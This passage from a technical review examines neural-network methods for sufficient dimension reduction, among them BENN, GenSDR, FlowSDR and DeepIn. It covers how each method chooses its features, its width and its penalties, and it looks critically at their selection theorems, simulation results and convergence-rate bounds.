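Tang and Li call the narrow layer a belt, and their Belted and Ensembled Neural Network (BENN) lets the user choose where to put it. The belt holds weighted sums of the inputs, as in Xu and Yu's network, if it comes directly after them and has no activation function. Putting several ordinary layers before the belt allows each of its units to hold a nonlinear function of the inputs, such as x1·x2.

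The autoencoder, an older kind of network, has the same shape but learns to reproduce its own inputs. With 100 independent inputs of equal variance, an autoencoder would be no more likely to keep x1, x2 and x3 than any other three. BENN's outputs depend on the target instead, so training favors features that help predict it.

Nonlinear features make the width of the belt less informative, because one feature, E(Y | X), is always enough to predict the mean of a single numerical target. In the running example, the belt would hold (x1 + x2)² + x3, and a reader would not learn that x1 + x2 and x3 matter separately. For a yes-or-no target, one nonlinear feature is enough for the whole distribution, since the probability of a yes determines the distribution. The width is more informative when the inputs affect several aspects of the distribution separately, such as its center and its spread.

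To capture the whole distribution, BENN predicts many transformations of the target at once. The method rests on an equivalence: R(X) is sufficient for the distribution exactly when

E[g(Y, t) | X] = E[g(Y, t) | R(X)] for every t,

provided that the family of functions g(Y, t), which Tang and Li call the ensemble, is rich enough to determine a distribution. The simplest such family consists of indicators that equal 1 if Y ≤ t and 0 otherwise. The expected value of an indicator is the probability that the target is at most t, and these probabilities for all t make up the distribution. Powers of Y, sines and cosines, or bell-shaped functions centered at different values can serve the same purpose. In practice the network has m outputs, one for each of m transformations, and all of them draw on the same belt. Training minimizes their total squared error.

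The version of the running example in which the noise grows with x4 shows why this works. A network that predicts only y needs just two weighted sums in its belt. The expected value of y² equals the squared mean plus the noise variance, which depends on x4, so a network that must also predict y² needs a third sum that carries x4.

Networks that predict more functions of the target need more data. Tang and Li simulated 50 inputs, some of which affected the mean of the target, y, and others its spread. They scored the learned features by their distance correlation with the true ones, which is 0 for independent quantities and at most 1. With 1,000 observations, a network that predicted only y scored 0.45, and one that predicted 1,000 bell-shaped transformations of y scored 0.37. With 8,000 observations, they scored 0.61 and 0.76. A network that predicted y and y² scored only 0.55 with 8,000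 observations, although y² should reveal the spread. Squaring magnifies extreme values, which may explain the poor result.

They also reduced 81 properties of 21,263 superconductors to a single nonlinear feature for predicting the critical temperature. The network trained to predict only the temperature gave one of the clearest plots, with the points close to a curve. But this network's feature is essentially the predicted temperature on another scale, so the tight curve is evidence of good predictions and only weak evidence that the materials have a simple structure.

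Tang and Li prove that the features of an optimal BENN are sufficient, and they derive a convergence rate for its predictions. The features may still carry more information than the minimum, even when the narrow layer has the right width.

### Randomness inside the network

Liang and colleagues respond to their own objection with StoNet, a network that adds a small amount of normal noise to every hidden unit, so that each layer amounts to a set of simple regressions on the layer before it. The target depends on the inputs only through the last hidden layer. That layer is therefore sufficient under the network's model of the data, but it is sufficient for the real target only to the extent that the trained model matches the real distribution. Only a linear or logistic regression follows the last hidden layer, so no flexible network can make up for a useless choice of features.

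StoNet's noise makes the hidden values unknown, so ordinary gradient descent no longer works. Training instead alternates between sampling plausible hidden values, given the inputs, the target and the current weights, and updating the regression in each layer. Liang and colleagues prove that if the noise is small enough, the training loss approaches that of an ordinary network as the amount of data grows. The procedure can use small batches of data, whereas older kernel methods for nonlinear features need a matrix with one row and one column per observation, which would have 452 million entries for the superconductor data. Tang and Li point out that the noise makes StoNet harder to interpret, because the same case can get different feature values on different passes.

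Generative methods use randomness to produce the target instead. They learn to draw samples from its distribution given the inputs, or to compute its density, and they feed the inputs in through a belt. Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *On Conditional Stochastic Interpolation for Generative Nonlinear Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, start from a random number η and move it along a straight line to the target:

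Y_t = (1 − t)·η + t·Y, with t running from 0 to 1.

A network learns the average velocity of this movement given the current position Y_t, the time t and the inputs X. To generate a new target value, the user draws a random starting point and follows the learned velocities. Xu and colleagues prove that the true velocity depends on the inputs only through the sufficient features R(X), so a network of the form g(R(X), Y_t, t) can learn R along with the velocity.

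One illustration of the method uses the target f(X)·ε, where ε is standard normal noise. The mean of this target is zero for every input, so a network that predicts the mean learns nothing about f. The velocities depend on the size of f, so a network that predicts them has to learn that size. Halfway along the path, the velocity at position y is 2y·(f² − 1)/(f² + 1). This is zero when f = 1. When f = 3 it is 1.6·y, because points have to move outward to reach the wider distribution.

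This method, GenSDR, adds a guarantee about finite samples. Under fairly strong conditions on the target's density, the distribution that the trained network generates converges to the true one. Xu and colleagues know of no earlier method for nonlinear features with such a result. They also prove that the optimal features keep all the information about the target, though these features may keep superfluous information too. In simulations with 50 inputs, 1,000 observations and a target of 20 numbers, GenSDR's features had a distance correlation of 0.83 with the true ones, compared with 0.66 for BENN. GenSDR's advantage over GSIR, a kernel method from 2013, was often small. GSIR scored 0.94 against GenSDR's 0.95 in one setting and was marginally ahead in another.

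Dong, Mcalinn and colleagues (2026), in *FlowSDR*, again use weighted sums, but learn the density of the target directly. Their network takes the sums BX and produces a smooth, increasing curve that turns the target into a standard normal variable. Where the curve is steep, it spreads the target values apart, so the density there must have been high. This gives a formula for the density of Y given BX, and they fit B and the curve to make the observed targets as probable as possible. If the curves are flexible enough, this amounts to maximizing the mutual information between the target and the sums. A simpler variant assumes a normal distribution and learns only its mean and variance.

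In the comparison below, the error is 0 if a method recovers the whole space and 1 if it misses at least one direction completely. All four data sets have 20 inputs, and all methods received the true number of features. The mean-only network is the one by Kapla, Fertl and Bura, and csMAVE is a version of MAVE for the whole distribution.

| What the inputs change | n | Mean-only network | BENN | csMAVE | Normal variant | FlowSDR |
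|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and spread | 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Same, heavy-tailed noise | 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Centers of a two-part mixture | 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Only the tails | 10,000 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.14 |

In the last row, the target has mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, and only the frequency of extreme values differs. FlowSDR can detect this difference, but the normal variant cannot by design. On the mixture, BENN and the mean-only network apparently found the direction that shifts the mean but missed the one that changes the variance. Both score about 1.41 on a second error measure that Dong and colleagues report. With two features among 20 inputs, this is the score for finding one direction and missing the other, whereas a random guess would score about 1.9. Dong and colleagues nevertheless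 describe both networks as close to random guessing. BENN's ensemble should in principle reveal the change in variance, so the result may depend on the transformations and settings used.

*Belted Engression* (Tan, Li and Xue, 2026) places the belt in a simpler generator, which takes the features and random noise and outputs a target value in one pass. Training minimizes the energy score, which is the average distance between generated and observed values minus half the average distance between two generated values. Suppose the target is −1 or 1 with equal probability. A generator that always outputs 0 scores 1, and one that outputs −1 and 1 equally often scores 1 − 1/2 = 0.5, so the correct distribution gets the lower score. Tan, Li and Xue prove that a set of features is sufficient exactly when some generator can reproduce the target's distribution from those features and noise alone. A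 belt that carries sufficient features therefore loses no predictive accuracy in principle, and it reduces the number of weights. As with the other nonlinear methods, any one-to-one transformation of the features would work equally well.

### Choosing the width

The simulations above mostly supplied the number of features, which is unknown for real data. Choosing too few hurts prediction more than choosing too many. In the running example, a belt of one weighted sum misses at least a ninth of the predictable variance. A belt of three sums misses none of it, and its only disadvantage is 164 more weights to estimate, 100 before the belt and 64 after it. In *Golden Ratio-Based Sufficient Dimension Reduction*, Yang and Yang (2024) prove more generally that the error tends to zero as the data grow if the belt is at least as wide as the true number of features, but stays above a fixed positive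 level if it is narrower.

Xu and Yu choose the width of the narrow layer by cross-validation, which trains a network at each width and keeps the one that predicts held-out data best. This protects against a layer that is far too narrow, but held-out error is nearly flat above the true width, so the width chosen often depends on chance. On weather data from Seoul with 21 inputs, cross-validation kept 19.6 features on average. Dong and colleagues tested selection by prediction error on simulated data with two true features, with one, two or three features as the options. In the setting with normal noise, it chose two in 56% to 77% of the runs, depending on the method and the number of inputs, and three in the rest. They consider a moderate excess harmless because it loses no information, but a superfluous feature is a false finding for a reader who wants to interpret the features.

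Yang and Yang therefore add a charge for every feature and choose the width k that minimizes

validation error + k · penalty.

Suppose that widths of one to four have validation errors of 2.00, 1.02, 1.01 and 1.00. Four features have the lowest validation error, but with a penalty of 0.05 per feature, the totals are 2.05, 1.12, 1.16 and 1.20, so two features have the lowest total. Yang and Yang prove that the chance of choosing the true width tends to 1 if, as the data grow, the penalty shrinks to zero more slowly than the random error in the comparison. This determines how fast the penalty should shrink but not how large it should be for a particular data set. Their theory also assumes that the noise is independent of the inputs, so it doesn't cover features that affect only the spread of the target.

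Yang and Yang use the golden ratio to search for the width, which takes at most 30 networks for 100 inputs. Testing every width from 1 to 100 would take 300, because they train each one three times and keep the best. They start with widths of about 38, 62 and 100 units. If the narrower layers predict nearly as well as the wider ones, after allowing for the penalty, they rule out all widths above 62. Otherwise they rule out those below 38. Each step keeps about 62% of the remaining range and needs only one new width, because one of the two inner points is reused. Once the range is small, they reduce the width one unit at a time until the error rises by more than the penalty.

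In a simulation with 60 inputs, the search reached the true width of three after six iterations. With 20 inputs and five true features, it chose only four features from 500 observations, which loses information, but found all five from 2,000. Dong and colleagues suspect that heavy-tailed noise could also cause selection by penalized squared error to choose too few features. Even without a penalty, selection by squared error chose one feature instead of two in up to 2% of their runs with such noise, while selection by absolute error never did.

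Real targets may not have an exact minimal dimension. Yang and Yang added a sixth feature, with a coefficient of only 0.001, to a simulated target with five. The validation error rose slightly when the narrow layer went from six units to five and sharply when it went from five to four, so the method selected five. They count this as a success and define an approximate dimension, the smallest width at which the network can match the true function within a set tolerance. How to choose that tolerance from data remains an open question.

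## DeepIn: learning features, variables and network size together

LassoNet and GCRNet discard input variables but do not merge the ones they keep. Xu and Yu's network merges the inputs into a few features but discards none of them. DeepIn does both in the same training, and it also shrinks the part of the network that turns the features into a prediction. Its prediction has the form

f(x) = g(Bx),

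where B is a square matrix with one row and one column for each input variable, and g is an ordinary network with several hidden layers.

### A square matrix in front of the network

DeepIn includes the standard network g as a special case, because B can be the identity matrix. The user does not have to know how many weighted sums the target depends on, since training determines how many rows of B stay nonzero.

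This freedom makes the network larger at the start. In the running example, B adds 10,000 weights to the first layer's 6,400, and the size of B grows with the square of the number of inputs. For the 48,157 gene expression profiles in the Alzheimer's data, B would have 2.3 billion weights. Tan, Liu and Lin cut the list to 192 genes in a separate screening step before training DeepIn, so B has only 36,864 weights.

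In *Generative adversarial learning with optimal input dimension and its adaptive generator architecture*, Tan, Zhou and Lin (2024) first used the square matrix to choose how many random numbers to feed a network that turns them into images or other data. In their simulations, adding more random numbers brought the generated data closer to the real data up to a point, then moved it further away. They put the matrix between the random numbers and the network and penalized its rows, so that training could find the best number. They had no reason to penalize the columns, because the random numbers are interchangeable. In DeepIn, each column belongs to a particular gene or pixel, so DeepIn penalizes the columns too.

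*Neural Network Machine Regression (NNMR)* (Zhang, Zhou and Song, 2026) uses a simpler front end that multiplies each input by its own learned number. This is equivalent to using a diagonal matrix B, so NNMR can discard variables but cannot merge them.

### The penalties

DeepIn's training minimizes

average loss + λ1 · R + λ2 · C + λ3 · (D + λ4 · S),

where

- R is the sum of the lengths of B's rows, which controls the number of features;
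- C is the sum of the lengths of B's columns, which controls the number of input variables;
- D is a depth penalty, which controls the number of layers in g;
- S is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in g.

Length has the same meaning here as in the group lasso.

B needs separate penalties on rows and columns because each penalty barely responds to the kind of surplus that the other removes. In the running example, the minimal B has the rows x1 + x2 and x3. Adding a stray weight of 0.1 on x4 to the first row increases that row's length from 1.414 to 1.418, so the row penalty hardly changes. Column 4, which was empty, now has a length of 0.1, so the column penalty rises by 0.1. If the stray weight instead creates a third row, 0.1·x1, the row penalty rises by 0.1 and the column penalty by only 0.005.

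The two penalties can also work against each other. Suppose the network splits the feature x1 + x2 into two identical rows, each ½·x1 + ½·x2, which g adds up. The row lengths still total 1.41, but the total length of the columns for x1 and x2 falls from 2 to 1.41. The column penalty therefore favors surplus features. The penalty on the weights of g counteracts this, because g now needs weights for two rows instead of one.

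The penalty S also closes the rescaling loophole that affects other selection networks, because shrinking B requires larger weights in g, which are now penalized too.

Shrinkage remains a problem because R and C are group lasso penalties rather than concave ones like GCRNet's. DeepIn relies on tuning to limit the effect of shrinkage.

### Layers that turn into the identity

DeepIn's error bound is best for a network whose depth stays fixed as the data grow, so surplus layers are a burden. Comparing depths would normally require training a new network for each one. Tan, Zhou and Lin found a way to let a single training run remove layers. They give all hidden layers the same width, so that the weights between two layers form a square matrix W. If W is the identity matrix and the layer's offsets a are zero, the weighted sums that the layer computes are just copies of the values it receives.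 The depth penalty is therefore

D = sum over the layers of (‖W − I‖ + ‖a‖),

where I is the identity matrix. It pulls each layer toward doing nothing, and a layer resists only if it reduces the loss. Tan, Zhou and Lin preferred to fix a generous width and adjust the depth because wide, shallow networks are usually easier to train than narrow, deep ones.

An identity matrix for 64 units contains 64 ones. The depth penalty D pushes these weights toward one, while the penalty S on individual weights pushes them toward zero, so D has to be stronger than S to keep them at one. The theorem for the 2024 network requires this ordering, with the row penalty strongest, the depth penalty weaker and the weight penalty weakest.

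An identity layer can be deleted without changing the predictions if the activation function is ReLU, as in both the 2024 network and NNMR. The values that reach a later layer are then zero or positive, and an identity layer passes them on unchanged. DeepIn uses ReQU, which turns negative numbers into zero and squares positive ones, so an identity layer turns a 3 into a 9, and a second one turns the 9 into 81. This loses no information, because different positive numbers have different squares, but deleting the layer would change the predictions. With ReQU, the depth penalty therefore simplifies a layer but doesn't make it removable unless the squaring is removed too.

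Tan, Liu and Lin's significance tests need the derivatives of the network, so ReQU suits them better than ReLU, whose derivative jumps at zero. ReQU belongs to the RePU family. *Differentiable Neural Networks with RePU Activation* (2023) explains that these functions have continuous derivatives, which makes networks built with them suitable for estimating the derivatives of a target function.

### Training and tuning

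The penalties have kinks at zero, and ordinary gradient steps jump back and forth across them. Suppose that a penalty moves a weight toward zero by 0.01 at every step. A weight of 0.004 then becomes −0.006, returns to 0.004, and never reaches zero. DeepIn therefore combines gradient steps with cutoffs:

1. Draw a small batch of training cases and compute the loss and the penalties.
2. Move B and the weights of g one step in the direction that reduces the total. At a kink, use one of the slopes that fit there (a subgradient).
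3. From time to time, set to zero every row of B shorter than τ1, every column shorter than τ2, and every weight of g smaller than τ3.

As the algorithm is written, a deleted row can become nonzero again before the next cutoff if this reduces the loss enough, so an early mistaken deletion can be reversed. In LassoNet, λ and the gradient step size determine the strength of the thresholding, whereas DeepIn's three cutoffs are additional settings, and setting τ2 slightly too high can remove a weak but relevant variable. Zhang and colleagues use cutoffs in much the same way. They choose the one for input variables by its performance on validation data, and reset a layer to the identity once its distance from the identity falls below 0.01 in simulations or 0.001 on real data.

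The four penalty strengths also need values. Trying ten values for each in every combination would take 10,000 networks. Tan, Liu and Lin tune them one after another, which takes 40:

1. Choose λ1, for the number of features, with the other three at zero.
2. Choose λ2, for the variables, with λ1 at its chosen value and the others at zero.
3. Choose λ3, for the depth, with λ1 and λ2 at their chosen values and λ4 at zero.
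4. Choose λ4, for the individual weights.

Features come before variables because the variables matter only through the features. Features also come before network size because the network g should match the number of features it receives. Depth comes before individual weights because Tan, Liu and Lin prefer shallow networks.

With this order, g has no penalty while λ1 and λ2 are being tested, so the rescaling loophole remains. Minimizing the total exactly could make B tiny and the first layer of g huge, with almost no penalty for any number of features. In practice, the penalties still have an effect because training starts from moderate weights and stops after a limited number of steps. But the number of rows that survive then depends on the starting values, step size and cutoffs as well as on λ1. The search also doesn't retune λ1 after removing the useless variables, though its best value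 may have changed.

DeepIn's algorithm takes its four penalty strengths as fixed inputs. For their 2024 network, Tan, Zhou and Lin instead increased the penalties step by step during the first half of training, until the redundant parts had vanished, and then relaxed them so that the remaining weights could recover from the shrinkage.

### The selection theorem and its conditions

Tan, Liu and Lin prove that DeepIn is selection consistent for all parts of the minimal structure. As the sample size grows, the probability tends to 1 that B has exactly d0 nonzero rows, that its nonzero columns correspond exactly to the relevant variables, and that g has shrunk to the smallest sufficient network. With suitable penalties, the number of inputs may grow exponentially with the sample size, and the number of relevant variables may grow as a power of the sample size. NNMR's theory keeps the number of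 relevant variables fixed.

The theorem requires strong signals. Every feature, variable and network weight in the minimal structure must exceed a threshold equal to the strongest penalty multiplied by the size of the minimal network. For a minimal network with 500 weights and a strongest penalty of 0.001, the threshold is 0.5. A large minimal network therefore needs very weak penalties or very strong signals, and neither is available for a disease that depends slightly on each of many genes.

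However, the penalties cannot be arbitrarily weak. The theorem limits the strongest penalty to a range that depends on how closely the network can approximate the true function, and it requires this approximation error to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. Chance patterns in the data shrink at about 1/√n, so penalties that shrank faster would eventually fail to suppress them.

A further condition is harder to accept, because it restricts the fitted network itself. The reasoning compares the fitted network with a pruned copy that lacks the redundant parts:

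1. Pruning raises the training loss by at most some amount Δ.
2. Pruning also saves the penalty on the redundant parts.
3. If the saving exceeds Δ, the pruned copy has the lower total. The fitted network then did not minimize the total, which is a contradiction, so it cannot have had redundant parts in the first place.

This argument works only if any redundant part that survives training carries a penalty of at least Δ, which the theorem assumes. With λ2 = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, a useless variable whose column has length 0.5 carries a penalty of 0.05, so the argument rules it out. If the column has length 0.005, the penalty is 0.0005 and the argument does not apply. One would expect penalized training to leave short columns like this. Raising λ2 to 0.2 would cover this column but not one of length 0.004, and the signal condition limits how far λ2 can rise. Choosing the penalties in advance cannot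 guarantee that the assumption holds, and checking it after training requires knowing which variables are redundant.

Two repairs seem possible. If pruning a short column always increased the loss in proportion to the column's length, a strong enough penalty would outweigh that increase at any length. This assumption concerns the loss function, so it is easier to judge than one about the fitted network. The cutoffs could also help, because every column remaining after truncation is longer than τ2 and so carries a penalty of at least λ2·τ2. But a network with truncated weights no longer minimizes the penalized loss exactly, and the theorem covers only the exact minimizer.

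Other selection theorems rest on different conditions. For the 2024 network, Tan, Zhou and Lin restrict how fast the penalties shrink and make two assumptions about the set of ideal weights. One is that, among equally good networks of the minimal depth, a smaller sum of absolute weights never comes with more nonzero weights. This assumption is also strong, but they could check it in simulations, where it appeared to hold. *Deep Multitask Learning for Mixed-Type Outcomes with Shared Sparsity* (2026) defines consistency relative to the whole set of best weight settings, because many settings give the same function. It also assumes a link between a network's distance from this set and how much worse the network performs on the full population. This link is a property of the problem and does not depend on what training finds.

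Zhang and colleagues prove a more modest result for NNMR, that the multipliers of relevant variables end up above a threshold and those of the others below it. The threshold depends on how much the weakest relevant variable matters, which a user does not know.

The theorem's restriction to the exact minimizer matters in practice because gradient descent can stop at other weights. *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* avoids this problem by using Stein's formula instead of the minimum of a penalized loss. DeepIn does not guarantee that its gradient steps, cutoffs and one-at-a-time tuning reach the network the theorem describes. The best available check is to run simulations in which the true structure is known.

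### Simulations with 200 inputs

Tan, Liu and Lin simulated four settings with 50 repetitions each. The target is a sum of separate effects in Setting 1, involves interactions in Setting 2, and is generated by a fully connected network in Setting 3. In Setting 4, the target is a yes-or-no outcome with interactions. Each setting has three levels of correlation between the inputs.

The table gives the relative prediction error (PE) for Setting 1. PE is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared target values. The networks with one, five and ten features use all 200 inputs and have a narrow first layer with one unit per feature. The true number of features is five.

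| Method | PE, correlation 0 | PE, correlation 0.1 | PE, correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.356 | 0.366 | 0.528 |
| One feature | 0.324 | 0.373 | 0.492 |
| Five features | 0.167 | 0.229 | 0.303 |
| Ten features | 0.192 | 0.248 | 0.335 |
| DFS | 0.314 | 0.407 | 0.485 |
| LassoNet | 0.358 | 0.294 | 0.541 |
| GCRNet | 0.275 | 0.429 | 0.457 |
| DeepIn | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.287 |

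DeepIn has the lowest error at every correlation level, between 46% and 56% below that of the standard network. The plain five-feature network achieves most of this reduction, with 95% of it at correlation 0, 71% at 0.1 and 93% at 0.2. A network with ten features, twice as many as necessary, still achieves 82%, 61% and 80%. In Setting 1, the gain in accuracy therefore comes mainly from merging 200 inputs into a few sums, which needs no penalties. However, the five-feature network was given the true number of features, while DeepIn had to find it. This number matters, since a network with a single feature does little or no better than the standard network.

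The source of the rest of DeepIn's gain is less clear. Tan, Liu and Lin credit the way DeepIn adapts the network's size to the number of features, but discarding about half of the inputs should also help. The comparison cannot separate the two effects because none of the seven competing methods is a version of DeepIn with one penalty switched off.

The activation function could also explain part of DeepIn's lead, because the main text specifies ReQU only for DeepIn. Two ReQU units can compute (x1 + x2)² exactly, one for positive sums and one for negative sums, whereas a ReLU network can only approximate the curve with straight segments. If the other methods, including the five-feature network, used ReLU, some of DeepIn's lead over them could come from this difference rather than from minimal structure.

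DeepIn's predictions are also still far from the best possible. Besides PE, Tan, Liu and Lin report the average squared distance between the predictions and the true, noise-free function. Comparing the two measures implies that noise makes up only 1% to 2% of the squared target values, so a perfect model would have a PE of about 0.02. DeepIn removes roughly half of the avoidable error in the standard network's predictions.

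The selection results for the same setting are as follows. The true positive rate is the share of relevant variables that a method selects.

| Method | True / false positive rate, correlation 0 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFS | 67.7% / 35.1% | 75.0% / 45.4% | 73.4% / 37.8% |
| LassoNet | 86.4% / 20.8% | 97.1% / 57.6% | 82.4% / 20.3% |
| GCRNet | 93.0% / 38.1% | 96.1% / 82.3% | 92.6% / 47.0% |
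| DeepIn | 95.6% / 1.0% | 90.7% / 9.0% | 95.9% / 6.3% |

These rates match the reported numbers of selected variables only if 100 of the 200 inputs are relevant. LassoNet, for example, selects 107.3 variables on average at correlation 0, which is 86.4 of 100 relevant ones plus 20.8 of 100 irrelevant ones. Setting 1 therefore has many relevant variables that act through a few sums. This suits DeepIn, whereas the competing methods work best with a few strong variables. GCRNet selected almost no irrelevant variables in Luo and Halabi's simulations with four relevant ones, but here it selects 38% to 82% of the irrelevant variables.

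At correlation 0, DeepIn selects about 97 variables on average, including one irrelevant variable, and misses four or five relevant ones. The five-feature network uses all 200, so for identifying which inputs matter, DeepIn improves on it far more than the small difference in PE suggests. At correlation 0.1, LassoNet and GCRNet find more of the relevant variables than DeepIn, although they do so by keeping 155 and 178 of the 200 inputs. This contradicts Tan, Liu and Lin's statement that DeepIn finds more of them than all three rivals.

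Some runs are much worse than the averages suggest. At correlation 0.2, DeepIn's false positive rate has a mean of 6.3% but a standard deviation of 19.3%. For example, the 50 runs would give roughly these figures if 45 kept no irrelevant variables and the other five kept nearly two thirds of them. A user with one data set cannot tell whether the list of selected variables came from a good run or a bad one.

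DeepIn selects 4.4, 5.3 and 4.3 features on average at the three correlation levels, close to the true five. But selection consistency requires the exact number, and by that standard the results are weaker. The means and standard deviations imply that at least a third of the runs at correlation 0, and nearly half of those at 0.2, ended with fewer than five features. These networks lack a feature that the best prediction needs. They still predict well on average, so the missing features were probably weak, and removing them barely reduces accuracy at this sample size.

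The results on network size are also mixed, although Tan, Liu and Lin describe DeepIn's network as much sparser than its rivals'. At correlation 0, 66% of its weights are zero, compared with 77% for GCRNet. DeepIn's network is the sparsest at the other two levels, with 78% and 80% zeros. Part of this may come from the depth penalty, since an identity matrix for 64 units is more than 98% zeros.

A test of NNMR covers the opposite case, in which only a few variables matter. Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 observations of 200 inputs, five of which affected the target, mostly through products such as x0³·x2². NNMR found 88% of the relevant variables on average, and 93% of its selections were correct. Four other methods were given the number of relevant variables, and each returned its top five. DFS got 24% of them right, and a network with a group lasso penalty got 46%. SHAP, a post-hoc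 method that scores each input's contribution in a trained network, got 78%, so most of the relevant variables could be found here without any penalty during training. The test is not fully independent evidence for the approach, because Ling Zhou worked on both NNMR and the 2024 network from which DeepIn descends.

In the other settings, DeepIn again selected close to the true number of features, about five in Settings 2 and 4 and about ten in Setting 3. Tan, Liu and Lin report average reductions in PE of 40%, 43% and 88% for Settings 1 to 3. For Setting 4, they report average improvements of 15% in accuracy and 11% in ranking positive cases above negative ones. The Setting 1 figure averages very different comparisons, across all seven rival methods and all three correlation levels. Against the five-feature network alone, DeepIn's PE is 6%, 25% and 5% lower.

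## Prediction error rates with and without the minimal structure

DeepIn predicted better than a standard network in simulations with 200 inputs, but a few simulated settings can't show how much the minimal structure helps in general. Convergence rates allow a broader comparison. They describe how fast a network's prediction error falls as the number of observations n grows, for the hardest function in a given class. The error is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the target's true expected value, so it excludes noise in the target.

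### The curse of dimensionality

Suppose that an analyst knows nothing about a function of d inputs except its smoothness β. Roughly speaking, β = 2 means that the function has bounded second derivatives. The statistician Charles Stone proved in 1982 that the best possible rate is then

n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

A simple method shows where this formula comes from. It divides the range of each input into m intervals, which gives m^d cells, and fits a separate polynomial in each cell.

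1. Within a cell, the function can differ from the best polynomial by about m^(−β). The squared approximation error is therefore about m^(−2β).
2. Every cell adds coefficients to estimate from the same n observations, so the estimation error is about m^d/n.
3. Finer cells reduce the first error and increase the second. The two are equal when m^(2β+d) = n, and both are then n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

This example assumes β = 2 and n = 10,000, and ignores constants and logarithms. With five inputs, the best m is 2.8, which gives about 167 cells and an error of about 0.017. With 200 inputs, cutting each range in half would create 2^200 cells. The best m is 1.05, so the method can hardly divide the ranges, and the error is about 0.83. Reaching 0.017 with 200 inputs would take about 5 × 10^90 observations.

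Even a modest number of inputs can keep the error rate from tending to zero. *Factor Augmented Sparse Throughput Deep ReLU Neural Networks for High Dimensional Regression* (2022) points out that this happens if the number of inputs grows like log n, where n is the sample size. For a sample of 10,000, the natural logarithm is only 9.2.

Someone who knew the representation matrix B could replace the 200 inputs with five features and get the error rate for five inputs. The open question is how close a network can come to that rate without knowing B.

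### DeepIn's error bound

Tan and colleagues prove that DeepIn's expected error is at most

a · (N·M)^(−4β/d0) + b · D² · T0 · (logarithms) / n.

The first term is the approximation error. N and M set the width and depth of the network g. The number of inputs does not appear in this term because g only has to approximate a function of d0 features. The factor a grows as a power of d0 (d0³ for β = 2).

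The second term is the estimation error. D is the number of layers, and T0 is the number of weights in the minimal network, counted as the nonzero weights of g plus d0·s0 for the matrix B. With five features and 100 relevant variables out of 200, B contributes 500 weights. It would contribute 1,000 without variable selection and 40,000 as a full square matrix. The estimation error is proportional to D², so doubling the depth quadruples it, which is why DeepIn penalizes extra layers.

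A wider network lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error because it has more weights. The two errors balance, as they do for the cells, when M is fixed and N is set to n^(d0/(2(2β+d0))), which is about 13 in the example with five features. DeepIn's rate is then n^(−2β/(2β+d0)) up to logarithmic factors, or about 0.017 instead of 0.83.

These figures compare rates and do not predict the error on a data set of this size. The estimation term is multiplied by about 151 million. For squared-error loss with an unbounded target, the final rate also replaces n with n/log⁵n, which is below 1 until there are about 330,000 observations. Other bounds of this kind have similar problems because their proofs are not designed to keep the constants small.

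The bound also depends on the conditions of the selection theorem, including the one on strong signals, and for some functions this condition becomes stricter as the data grow. If η is the approximation error before squaring, the strongest penalty must be at least about η/√T0. Every signal must exceed that penalty times T0, so the threshold for signals is at least about η·√T0. For the hardest functions of five features, T0 is about 167 and η is 0.13 at 10,000 observations, so the threshold is 1.7. At a million observations, T0 is about 2,150 and η is 0.046, so the threshold is 2.2. With β = 2, the threshold rises with the number of observations whenever there are more than four features, but there is no reason to expect stronger signals in a larger data set.

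Easy functions avoid this problem. In the running example, six ReQU units can fit the target exactly, with two for (x1 + x2)² and four for x3, since x3 = ((x3 + 1)² − (x3 − 1)²)/4. The minimal network then stays the same size as the amount of data grows, and its error can fall about as fast as 1/n, which is faster than the worst-case rate.

### Low-dimensional inputs and nonlinear belts

Another way to avoid the curse of dimensionality is to assume that the inputs have a simple structure. Photographs of one object from every angle contain thousands of pixels but vary in only a few ways, so they lie close to a curved low-dimensional surface called a manifold. Jiao, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Nonparametric Regression on Approximate Manifolds*, prove that an ordinary ReLU network achieves the error rate n^(−2β/(2β+d_M)) if the inputs lie exactly on a manifold of dimension d_M. For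 d_M = 5, this again gives 0.017. If the inputs only lie near the manifold, d_M·log d replaces d_M, and the error rises to 0.30 with d = 200 input variables.

Tan and colleagues consider their result stronger because the manifold bound also contains a factor of d, whereas theirs depends on d0 alone. Jiao and colleagues considered that linear factor an improvement because many earlier bounds grew exponentially with d. The intrinsic dimension, d_M, creates a larger difference between the two bounds. As Tan and colleagues quote it, the manifold bound includes a factor of (6/τ)^(2·d_M), where τ is smaller for more sharply curved manifolds. At τ = 1 and d_M = 5, this factor is about 60 million.

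The two results rest on different assumptions, neither of which implies the other. In the running example, the target depends on only two sums even though the one hundred independent inputs do not lie near a low-dimensional manifold. Points on a circle form a one-dimensional manifold, but the target x1 + 2·x1·x2 on that circle depends on two sums. Tan and colleagues' remark that d0 serves as the intrinsic dimension is therefore an analogy between the formulas. The manifold assumption may be more plausible for highly redundant inputs, such as neighboring pixels.

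Tang and Li's belted network has a much slower guaranteed rate, about n^(−2/(d+2)), when the belt is at least two units narrower than the input. The exponent does not depend on the belt's width. The network's features may be nonlinear functions of all d inputs, and Tang and Li assume only that these functions have bounded slopes (β = 1). Learning such a feature is as hard as learning any other function of d inputs, so the narrow belt only makes it easier to predict the outcome from the features. With 200 inputs and 10,000 observations, n^(−2/(d+2)) is 0.91.

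Tang and Li state that their network nevertheless converges faster than one without dimension reduction. The gain presumably comes from predicting many transformations of the target through one shared belt. It can't come from a better exponent for a single target, because n^(−2/(d+2)) is Stone's optimal rate for β = 1. Ignoring constants, their theory puts the best number of transformations for 50 inputs, two features and 8,000 observations at only about nine, but the most accurate network in their simulations used 1,000.

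### What a standard network already achieves

DeepIn's exponent would be a strong argument for explicit recovery if standard networks could not match it. Three results show that they can.

Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, study functions built in stages from simpler ones. The simplest in their class are multi-index models with k weighted sums. For functions of this kind, a network fitted by least squares achieves the rate n^(−2β/(2β+k)) up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of inputs. The proof uses a network with a special sparse pattern of connections and a smooth, S-shaped activation function.

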